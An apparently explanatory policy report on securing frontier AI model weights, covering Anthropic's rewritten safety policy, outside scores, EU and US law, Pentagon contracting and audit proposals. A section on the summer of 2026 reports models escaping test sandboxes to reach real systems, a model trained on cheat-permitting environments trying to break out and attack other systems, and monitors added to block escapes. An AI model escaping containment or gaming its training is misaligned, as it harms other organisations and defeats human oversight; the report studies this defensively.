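Anthropic's new policy is stricter about reporting and, on paper, about insiders, but it requires less of the company acting alone. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, so protection against state attackers, previously a condition for going ahead, is now a recommendation.

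Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, US politics had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to reach the higher levels alone. It supported the last reason by quoting RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible". This is a good reason not to promise SL5, but Anthropic's own recommendation is SL4. A better argument would have been that the output limits at SL4 would make it hard to serve customers.

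The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. To do so, Anthropic had to admit the overall danger and press the US government to act. When Anthropic rewrote the policy, it made this exception the basis of the new version.

Anthropic must now delay a model that crosses its AI-research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors that will soon have one are managing the risks well and that its own safeguards are worse. Neither requirement applies in a close race against a rival with weak security, when the temptation to hurry is greatest, though Anthropic says it might pause anyway.

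The threshold is hard to cross. A model qualifies if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed largely because of automation. In July Anthropic excluded a third case, in which AI tools only keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. That exclusion makes sense for detecting runaway acceleration, but not for deciding how well to protect a model, because a thief could use those tools to speed up a rival's research whether or not the industry as a whole was accelerating.

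### Goals that Anthropic grades itself

Anthropic now sets its security targets in a public roadmap and reports whether it has met them. One project was to build a mock research environment under extreme security, to find out how much the security would slow staff down. In May Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could do more urgent work on securing its systems.

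In October the company said it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal. It had built prototypes and started to introduce some of the controls, but it had not concentrated on physical security. In May it had said it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. The SL5 draft depends on such networks, so this is a reason to doubt that a developer could adopt it by 2028.

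The largest goal in Anthropic's roadmap is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. Anthropic thinks its models could fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, so such models might exist before the improvements are finished. The company redacts parts of the roadmap to avoid helping attackers, which also limits how much of its self-assessment outsiders can check.

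### How outsiders grade the promises

SaferAI's researchers scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary). They adapted the criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation and gave less credit for "we may" than for "we will". Different researchers reviewed every score for consistency.

| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
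| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| xAI | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% |

A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2, so it does not cover the 2026 rewrite.

The researchers gave each company two scores on security, one for how clearly it stated its goal and one for how well it described its measures. Meta scored 75% for its goal and 10% for its measures. OpenAI scored 10% for its goal and 40% for its measures, because it described safeguards without saying how much protection would be enough. Amazon scored highest on measures, at 74%, with nearly three pages of details such as the encryption standards it uses. xAI scored zero.

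These grades assess documents, so a company with excellent security and a vague policy would score badly. They also involve judgement, and SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall. The low scores are still informative about accountability, since only Anthropic and OpenAI described any substantial outside check that their security measures were sufficient, and each scored 25% for it.

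The public has little more than informed guesses about the security that companies have actually built. On 30 May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were moving from SL2 to SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that others were much further behind. This is one expert's judgement, and she published no audit to support it.

### Have they kept their promises?

Some of the known lapses are minor. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushing them.

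The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a later and more serious lapse, which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. It shows that a company can announce a safeguard and leave a large group of users outside it for 11 months. It doesn't show that Anthropic's protection against theft failed, because the filters are part of its safeguards against misuse. The public learned of the lapse from Anthropic's own risk report in August, which is some evidence that the new reporting duty works.

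SaferAI's researchers note that xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits.

Outsiders would struggle to detect a broken security promise. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but the review doesn't cover whether those procedures worked. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report in only two cases: when the report covers a model past the AI-research threshold and leaves out important information, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one.

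### What changed after the summer of 2026

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, in the tests in which its models reached real systems.

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It then made three main changes:

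- An automatic monitor watches for attempts to escape a test. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.
- The riskiest internal cybersecurity tests moved to stronger isolation.
- Outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards must commit to a set of rules. They should block internet access by default, check the barrier before every test, and have the model itself look for a way out under close supervision.

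Under the rules, testers should also write "You should not access the internet" in their instructions instead of "You do not have internet access". Anthropic's models had been told they had no access, so when they found a working connection, they may have concluded that the systems they reached were simulated. Testers should also make sure that the task has a solution, because a model that can't succeed within its instructions is more likely to break them.

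Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. A badly designed training environment can teach a model to cheat. In an experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, and the model then tried to break out of simulated test environments and attack other systems. The result supports treating the quality of training environments as a security matter, though Anthropic doesn't claim that cheating alone caused the summer's incidents.

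The new measures address the failures that Anthropic identified, but they came late. The office of US Representative Casar pointed out in a letter that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started looking for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed its own. Anthropic later conceded that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added a test with a deliberate configuration error and no permitted solution.

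### Does competition erode these promises?

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. SaferAI's researchers say that several companies judge their own risks relative to their competitors', so standards could fall across the industry without any company appearing to fall behind.

Opponents of regulation reply that developers have strong commercial reasons to guard their models. Anthropic's conduct before the incidents supports this argument. In April 2026, it judged that its newest model would attract well-resourced attackers, so it temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. It also cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing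 clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Some of these measures protect against insiders whom its 2025 standard did not cover.

That effort did not extend to the tests, especially those run by outside firms. When a model escaped from one of these tests, the immediate victim was another organisation, so Anthropic had less commercial reason to prevent escapes than to prevent the theft of its own weights. Three incidents at one company can't prove that this is why Anthropic gave the tests the lowest priority. But the pattern is consistent with Nevo's point that a company bears only part of the harm from a breach. In 2026 Anthropic also loosened its promise to protect its models against states, which is consistent with the same point.

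## What do laws and government contracts already require?

Anthropic could loosen its security promises because they were self-imposed. Laws are harder to escape, but those in force by December 2026 still leave developers a lot of freedom. Most require developers either to have "adequate" or "appropriate" security or to publish a security policy and follow it. None sets a minimum as specific as RAND's SL3.

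### The EU's duty to protect the model

The EU's AI Act places its strictest security duty on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55(1)(d), the provider must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. That covers the weights and the machines that hold them, but probably not algorithmic insights, such as those discussed in OpenAI's staff forum.

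The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, defines "adequate" more precisely. Developers can show that they comply by signing and using the code, or in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, a developer sets a security goal that names the attackers its safeguards should stop. The goal must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state (roughly RAND's OC3), as well as any others the developer should expect given what its models can do. A developer might therefore be able to argue that it need not plan for states, but leaving out insiders would be much harder to justify. Anthropic's 2025 standard, which excluded employees with lasting access to the weights, is thus hard to reconcile with the code.

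The code then lists safeguards. The developer keeps a register of every place it stores the weights, encrypts the weights, and limits which people and programs can reach them. It checks the backgrounds of staff who could get access. It also uses measures such as running the model in a sandbox to guard against self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the company. Independent reviews and simulated attacks test these safeguards. A developer may replace a listed safeguard with another that achieves the same objective.

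A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The exemption is sensible in principle, but developers and regulators may disagree about which models qualify, because a model can be weaker than a public one at most tasks and still be much better at finding software flaws.

### What the Commission can do about it

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but models already on sale by then have until August 2027. According to EUbusiness, the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, was to spend the first year helping providers comply. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains that the EU has since postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but enforcement against model providers began as planned on 2 August 2026.

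The European Commission can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

By early September the Commission had asked some leading developers about their cybersecurity, safety and copyright practices. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) calls this the first reported use of the new powers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests but didn't name the recipients. She said some developers received none because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

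The Commission can reasonably start with documents, because questioning a model can't reveal whether an administrator could copy its weights. But to check what a developer does in practice, the Commission would need independent test results or its own experts to examine the systems.

### Data centres and chips in EU law

Two broader EU laws cover many of the firms that developers depend on. NIS2 is a directive on the security of important services, and each member state has to write it into its own law. It covers cloud companies, data-centre operators and electronics manufacturers, usually once they have at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in turnover. It can also cover a developer that offers a cloud service. The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU, wherever the manufacturer is based.

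| | NIS2 | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Security duty | "Appropriate and proportionate" measures, including access control and supply-chain security | Products without known exploitable flaws when they go on sale, and security updates afterwards |
| Reporting | First warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 | The same deadlines, for flaws that attackers are using and for severe incidents |
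| Who checks | National authorities, which can inspect and order audits; they supervise the most important firms most closely | The manufacturer for most products; an outside body for some sensitive ones |
| Maximum fine | At least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for "essential" firms; €7 million or 1.4% for "important" ones | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |
| Date | National laws due by October 2024; some countries were late | Reporting from 11 September 2026; the rest from 11 December 2027 |

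NIS2 does little about chip factories outside the EU, and Taiwan makes most of the advanced AI chips. The Cyber Resilience Act can apply to those chips when someone sells them in the EU. If someone stole a chip maker's firmware key, the maker would probably have to report it within a day.

Neither law was written for data vendors. A labelling company that offers no cloud service and sells no software may fall outside both and be left with the GDPR's duties for personal data.

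### Publishing a policy is different from being secure

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders.

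SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable but doesn't require the company to promise much. If a developer writes that two people must approve every export of weights and then lets one person do it, it has broken the law. Suppose a second developer promises "appropriate information security standards", the phrase xAI used, and lets any administrator export the weights alone. Its weights are less safe, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove that it broke its promise. The law could therefore encourage companies to make vaguer promises.

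A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from turning its requirement to protect against nation-states into a recommendation.

The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion brings in that much in about 26 minutes. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and they may be the most likely to know that a firm is ignoring its own framework.

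In California, a developer must tell the state about stolen model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. This leaves a large gap, because a developer could find a copy of its best model on a foreign server and have no duty to report it until someone was hurt. Under the EU's code, a developer has five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights.

New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, takes the same approach. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, and the penalty rises to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. If auditors compare a company's practices only with its own policy, the second developer in the example above could pass every year.

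### How the Pentagon checks its contractors

Governments can also set security conditions when they buy goods and services. The US defence department, also called the Department of War, uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether contractors protect the government's information. Its requirements also apply to subcontractors.

Level 1 covers ordinary contract information that the government doesn't intend to publish. A contractor assesses itself every year against 15 basic requirements. Level 2 covers more sensitive unclassified information, such as certain engineering drawings. The contractor assesses itself every three years against the 110 requirements of SP 800-171, a NIST standard for protecting such information. A company representative also confirms each year that the contractor still complies. A firm that doesn't reach the required level can't win the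 contract.

Phase 2 of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) would have required many Level 2 contractors to have an assessment by an independent firm from 10 November 2026. On 13 July the Department of War suspended Phase 2, saying it wanted to lower barriers for smaller businesses and replace "bureaucratic compliance". MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that, under a memo of 3 September, contracting officers must remove requirements for outside assessments from both existing and new contracts.

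The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that more than half of respondents to a consultation favoured a pause and some reform. Many of them would have had to pay for the assessments, so the result is unsurprising. She also argued that "compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment describes a single moment. That is true, but a self-assessment has the same weakness, and the person doing it wants the company to pass.

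The underlying duties remain. Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) lists them, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting cyber incidents.

False statements about security can also be expensive. In November two related contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million to settle claims that they had charged the government while knowing they didn't meet its security requirements. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government alleged missing security plans, inaccurate assessments and an unsuitable cloud provider, but didn't allege a breach. A company can therefore pay heavily for poor security even if nobody has exploited it. But the settlement came almost nine years after the alleged false claims began in January 2018, and an AI model stolen in the meantime would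 have been obsolete by then.

### Extending the scheme to model weights

CMMC does little to protect AI models at present, because it covers information that belongs to the government or that a firm holds on its behalf. If the Pentagon gives a developer sensitive maintenance records, the developer has to protect them. But CMMC would not normally cover the weights of a model that the developer built for the general market.

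The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence policy act, is meant to close that gap. It orders the department to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and to put the requirements into its contracts. The framework must build on existing schemes such as CMMC as far as possible. It covers model weights, source code, training data, the software used to test whether a model is trustworthy, and "details of any methods and algorithms" used to develop the system. Unlike the AI Act, Section 1513 therefore explicitly protects algorithmic insights.

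The requirements must be proportionate to the harm that theft or tampering would do. The strictest requirements, for the most capable models, must give protection similar to that of national security systems, which are the government computers used for intelligence, military command and classified work. This would be far more demanding than the EU's code and closer to the SL5 draft.

The duty would apply to any firm that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such AI under an agreement with the department. It could apply directly to a data-centre company. A labelling firm that works only for the developer would not meet that definition, so the department would have to bind it through flow-down terms, as CMMC already does with subcontractors.

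If a developer sold the same model to the Pentagon and the public, everyone would benefit from the protection it had to give the weights. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) suggests that the rules could become a standard for the wider market. But they wouldn't cover a developer's newest research model until the Pentagon acquired it, and a foreign state may want that model most. A developer could also avoid the rules by not selling to the Pentagon, and the two sides sometimes fall out, as the Pentagon and Anthropic did over contract terms in February 2026.

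### How far the work had got by December 2026

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework, only for a progress report to Congress, which was due by 16 June 2026. After that date, the consultancy Elevate's *AI Framework for CMMC* still described the framework as unfinished. Elevate also lists controls it expects contractors to need, such as logging every exchange with a model, but Section 1513 contains no such list.

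Even a finished framework would not bind contractors until the department changed its contract rules. Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA* notes that such changes can take two to four years or longer. CMMC grew out of the defence act for fiscal 2020 and entered its first phase in November 2025, nearly six years later. At that pace, Section 1513 would take effect in late 2031, well after the date by which the SL5 Task Force wants developers to be ready for attacks by the most capable states.

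The department may not be in a hurry. Congress told it to weigh better security against slower AI development. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, cite a January memo in which Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins", and they urge Congress to check that the department takes security seriously when it weighs the two. The suspension of outside assessments six months later gives their concern some support. It also means the AI requirements would be added to a scheme that currently relies mainly on contractors' own assessments.

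Data marking is another difficulty. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports complaints at a congressional hearing on 18 November that the department marks sensitive information so inconsistently that small firms protect whole packages of data when only a little of it needs protection. A file of weights is easy to label, but "details of any methods" could include many of a research team's conversations, so the department will need to define the phrase more narrowly if it wants firms to comply.

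The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Department of Defense 180 days to adopt a policy for protecting itself against threats such as tampering with models, extracting them and attacking their supply chains. It also required a review of current practice by 31 August 2026. Neither duty binds developers directly, though Congress could use the review to identify missing contract terms.

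Another section of the act, 6601, directs the National Security Agency to set out how to defend AI against theft and sabotage by foreign governments. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes this as guidance, so developers could ignore it. It could still be useful, because the agency knows more than any company about how foreign governments attack.

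The next year's act was unfinished at the start of December. The House of Representatives had passed its version in July, but the Senate had not voted on one, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. An early draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a late push to add limits on chip exports. Those limits would not make developers guard their weights better.

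### Voluntary federal measures

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. National Law Review calls this a requirement, but also describes the framework as voluntary and notes that the order rules out a permit system. A developer that refused would therefore probably not break the law, though it might lose goodwill with the government, a large customer.

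Early access lets officials find out what a model can do, and so how much protection it needs, but it doesn't protect the weights. If the government tested a model on its own machines instead of the developer's, there would be another copy of the weights to guard.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but no court can enforce it. Most other AI commitments cover only developers, but this one includes Nvidia, a hardware supplier. An outside auditor could add something SB 53 lacks if the auditor can examine security as well as paperwork and the public learns when a company fails.

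### The United Kingdom and China

The UK has no law that sets security requirements specifically for frontier models. Its 2018 network-security regulations require cloud providers above a certain size to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures, with fines of up to £17 million. A government code for AI cybersecurity, published in January 2025, covers developers more directly, but it is voluntary.

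China's Cybersecurity Law requires every network operator to follow a protection scheme with five grades. Operators grade each system by the harm an attack on it would do, and higher grades require stricter safeguards, registration with the police and regular assessments. Since January 2026, the most serious violations have carried fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). Chinese developers therefore have security duties even if they have published no framework. However, the scheme, like NIST's baselines, doesn't specify which attackers a system must withstand.

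### Which duties reach which firms

| Instrument | Developers | Hardware and data-centre firms | Data processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Only through the developer's contracts | Only through the developer's contracts |
| NIS2 | If they offer a listed service, such as cloud computing | Most data-centre operators and larger electronics makers in the EU | If they offer a listed service |
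| Cyber Resilience Act | For software that customers install | For chips and servers sold in the EU | For software they sell |
| GDPR | For personal data | For personal data they handle | For personal data |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Large developers must publish a policy and follow it | No | No |
| CMMC | If they hold the Pentagon's sensitive information | The same | The same, including as subcontractors |
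| Section 1513 (not yet in force) | If they supply AI to the Pentagon | If they store or host that AI for the Pentagon | Probably only through flow-down terms |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | No | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary, for those that signed | Voluntary; Nvidia signed | No |

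## How could a common standard be adopted and enforced?

Other US industries have had to turn security advice into rules that firms follow. Mitch and colleagues compared the regimes for nuclear plants, chemical sites, health care, electricity, card payments and government suppliers, then sketched four options for frontier AI.

Other industries have mandatory security standards for three reasons. First, one careless electricity company can cause blackouts for its neighbours, so the industry needed a minimum standard that every company met. Second, a failure at a chemical or nuclear site could kill people who have no dealings with the company, which gives the company too little reason to prevent it. Third, governments want contractors to protect the secrets they share with them. The danger to outsiders is also the strongest reason to regulate frontier AI developers.

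### What makes a regime work

Mitch and colleagues conclude that a regime needs a capable body to run it, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and consequences for failure. Where one of these was weak, firms were less likely to comply.

The body that enforces a common standard needs legal power and enough staff. For years an industry group, NERC, ran voluntary reliability and security rules for the US electricity grid, and some companies didn't fully follow them because nobody could force them to. In 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout, Congress gave NERC the power to impose penalties. HIPAA, the US law on health records, had legal force but too few people to enforce it. It covers more than a million organisations, yet the number of investigators fell to 60 at one point. Legal power can also lapse, and the government can no longer enforce CFATS, the regime for high-risk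 chemical sites, because the law that authorised it expired in 2023.

The requirements have to suit the industry. CFATS set 18 security goals and let each chemical facility choose how to meet them. Requiring a perimeter fence would make little sense for a laboratory on an open university campus, which could control access to one building instead. The payment-card industry uses more detailed rules, because shops, banks and payment firms handle card data in similar ways. A regime for frontier AI could combine the two approaches. Every developer stores and copies weights, so a detailed rule on exporting weights would suit them all. Their research teams work in different ways, so developers would need more freedom in how they protect algorithmic insights.

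Self-assessment is a weak check. The US defence department once let contractors vouch for their own security, but a 2019 audit of a sample found that they had not consistently applied the required controls. Some lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Outside checks can fail too. Researchers found that some scanning tools for payment-card certification missed known flaws, so firms with serious weaknesses received certificates. The nuclear regulator makes better use of limited staff by requiring plants to report on their own performance and sending inspectors to those with repeated or serious problems.

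The consequences of failing to meet the standard have to matter to the firm. A nuclear plant can't operate without a licence, which the regulator can suspend or revoke. A contractor that loses its clearance for classified work loses only that business, and may decide that the business isn't worth the effort of complying. Regulators usually give a firm a list of faults and a deadline for fixing them, and reserve suspension and other harsh penalties for serious, repeated or wilful failures.

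### A mandatory federal regime

The strictest option from Mitch and colleagues needs an act of Congress. The act would turn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models with developers' consent, into a regulator. Developers would go through five steps:

1. The developer registers its model and reports how much computing power it used in training.
2. The regulator places the developer in one of three tiers. The top tier starts at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the same threshold as California's SB 53.
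3. The developer writes a security plan. In the top tier, the plan must explain how it will stop state attackers, with protection at roughly SL3 to SL4.
4. The regulator reviews the plan and inspects the company. Government hackers may also attack its systems.
5. The developer reports serious incidents within 72 hours, and lesser ones every three months.

A developer that failed an inspection might have 30 days to fix a critical fault and 90 days to fix a moderate one. If it missed the deadline, fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day, up to perhaps 2% of annual revenue. A developer with revenue of $20 billion would reach that limit, $400 million, after 78 days. After that, the regulator's main threat would be its power to halt the training or release of frontier models.

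Computing power is a crude measure of risk. A developer that trains on the answers of a rival's model may need less computing power to reach similar abilities, so it could fall into a lower tier. The lowest tier in the example has no minimum, so a student who trained a small model might have to register it unless the law made an exception. But a developer can estimate computing power before training begins, while it may not discover a dangerous ability until afterwards.

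### Authorisation to sell to the government

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, approves cloud services for US government agencies. It gives each service a low, moderate or high impact level, the same levels that NIST's baselines use. An accredited outside firm tests the service against the controls for its level. Once the service is authorised, other agencies can reuse the assessment. The provider must continue to scan for flaws and report problems, and can lose its authorisation if it fails to meet the requirements.

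Agencies already use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through approved clouds, but Mitch and colleagues point out that the developers don't have to apply the full set of controls to their own development systems. An agency could therefore use a secure server to run a model that someone had tampered with during training.

Their second option would extend FedRAMP to the developer:

1. A government office sets an impact level based on the data the model will handle and the decisions it will inform.
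2. The developer chooses an accredited assessor to test its security.
3. The developer submits a security plan with its evidence.
4. The office grants an authorisation, perhaps for two years.
5. The developer scans for flaws, reports incidents and undergoes a new assessment after major changes to the model.

The White House could start this through its budget office and federal purchasing rules, without waiting for Congress. But the example sets the levels very high. Models that handle personnel records would need up to SL3, those that handle law-enforcement data SL4, and those that handle secret intelligence SL5. Nobody has shown that a working developer can reach SL5, so at first the government might have no authorised supplier for its most sensitive work. When FedRAMP's approvals ran late, some agencies used uncertified services, and they might do so again.

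Purchasing rules also depend on the government and the developer wanting to do business with each other, and they have little influence over a company that the government has already excluded. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that in March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use the company's models.

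### Certification by the industry

In the third option, developers, security experts and non-voting government representatives would set up a body to write the standard, accredit auditors, issue certificates and settle disputes. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept its decisions. If the body withdrew a member's certificate, it would publish the reasons.

Developers who write their own standard might make it too easy to meet. A US government review found that the electricity industry's rules did not fully cover the practices recommended by a leading standards body. But developers know their own systems best and may be more willing to follow rules they helped to write.

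Mitch and colleagues doubt that such a body could enforce its rules, and say that NERC and the payment-card scheme depended on government powers. That is true of NERC, but card companies enforce their standard largely through contracts. A shop that ignores the standard can face penalty fees from its bank or lose the ability to take cards.

Most AI developers depend on a small number of chip makers and cloud companies. If those suppliers required a security certificate before providing a large training cluster, developers would find it hard to refuse. However, several big cloud companies also build models or own shares in developers. These companies would be deciding whether their rivals could get computing power, so competition authorities would probably want to examine the arrangement.

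### Voluntary collaboration

The mildest option leaves developers to regulate themselves but gives them more help. Officials would work with them on standards, share intelligence about attackers, test their defences and let them use government programmes for vetting staff. Some of this help, especially the vetting, would be useful under any regime.

Even voluntary help needs staff. Brackett (2026) writes in *Supply chain* that the government has dissolved the Cyber Safety Review Board, and that both CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and NIST's database of software flaws have had backlogs and funding problems. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* says that the Office of the National Cyber Director has a few dozen staff and a large mandate, and that some of its AI specialists left in the summer of 2026.

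### How reliable are the ratings?

Mitch and colleagues rate each option on how much security it would achieve, how likely firms are to comply, and how well it limits the burden on industry. The last column here reverses the third rating, so "high" means a heavy burden.

| Option | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory federal regime | High | High | High |
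| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary collaboration | Low | Low | Low |

These are judgements about designs that nobody has tried. They draw on case studies and 17 interviews, few of them with current employees of AI developers. Mitch and colleagues also say they had too little public data to tell which existing regimes produce the best security.

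The high rating for a mandatory regime depends on Congress giving it lasting powers and enough staff, and CFATS and HIPAA show that this may not happen. AI has the advantage that there are few frontier developers to oversee. When HIPAA had 60 investigators for more than a million organisations, each had to cover over 16,000. If there were ten frontier developers, 60 investigators would be enough to assign six to each. The harder task would be finding 60 people who understand both AI systems and security and would accept a government salary.

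The burden ratings are less convincing. The same study elsewhere rates the burden of industry certification as "moderate", not low. Most of the burden should come from the safeguards, so a certificate that really required SL3 would take nearly as much work as a law that did. Industry certification looks less burdensome mainly because Mitch and colleagues expect its standard to be weaker.

The options can also follow one another. Electricity companies wrote and tested their rules voluntarily before Congress made them binding. Developers could likewise test RAND's SL3 controls voluntarily, so Congress could see which ones work before making any compulsory.

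### What an auditor would need to see

Every option except voluntary collaboration relies on audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts get secure access to a developer's private information, check the developer's claims, and compare its practices with relevant standards. The auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. They might need training records, details of its chip use, minutes of safety decisions and interviews with staff.

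The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit gives, whereas RAND's security levels (SLs) measure the strength of a firm's defences. A firm could therefore claim SL3 security on the basis of a weak AAL-1 audit. The last column of the table below gives an example of how an auditor might find out who can copy a model's weights.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Who can copy the weights? |
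|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly what the company provides; the best of current practice | Reads the company's list of people with access |
| AAL-2 | More internal information and fewer of the company's own statements | Compiles the list from the storage system and interviews administrators |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still; not yet feasible | Searches for accounts and copies that the company did not mention |
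| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception; not yet feasible | Establishes that there is no hidden account or copy |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced developers. Audits at these levels should catch honest mistakes, such as a forgotten copy on a test server, but a company might still be able to deceive its auditor.

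Auditors also need a reason to report bad news. When the developer chooses and pays its auditor, as it would under the FedRAMP-style option, it may pick a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, use standard contract terms and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees US accounting firms. A regulator could go further and assign the auditors itself. The paper has many listed authors, some of whom work for organisations that could benefit from more audits, such as UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, though the safeguards it proposes would make it harder for auditors to be lenient.

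An audit produces a list of a developer's weaknesses, which would be very useful to a thief. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on the developer's premises and under strict confidentiality agreements. The public would get a summary, while the company's board and perhaps regulators would get the full report. The auditors should also leave their working papers on the developer's machines. Otherwise, a firm that audited five developers would hold a list of weaknesses for each one and become a target itself.

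Audit findings should expire when the facts behind them change. Brundage and colleagues suggest thorough periodic reviews, extra reviews after major incidents or releases, and automatic monitoring of settings that change quickly.

The six signatories of the White House accord will hire outside auditors before there is a common standard to audit against. On 3 December 2026, they agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditor's stated task is to monitor "model safety", which may not include checking who can copy the models' weights.

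### Lawsuits, insurers and customers

The False Claims Act lets the US government punish false statements about security without a new regulator. The government can recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. A whistleblower can bring the case and keep part of the proceeds. Freshfields reports in *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) that the Justice Department reached a steady series of cybersecurity settlements in 2025, and it expects the Pentagon's coming AI rules to be a prime target for such cases.

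The False Claims Act can also apply to suppliers. A data vendor could be liable if it knowingly gave a developer false security assurances that led the developer to make a false claim to the government. But the Act protects only federal money and, like California's SB 53, it is harder to enforce when a company's security promises are vague. A detailed common standard would give courts specific requirements against which to judge a company's claims.

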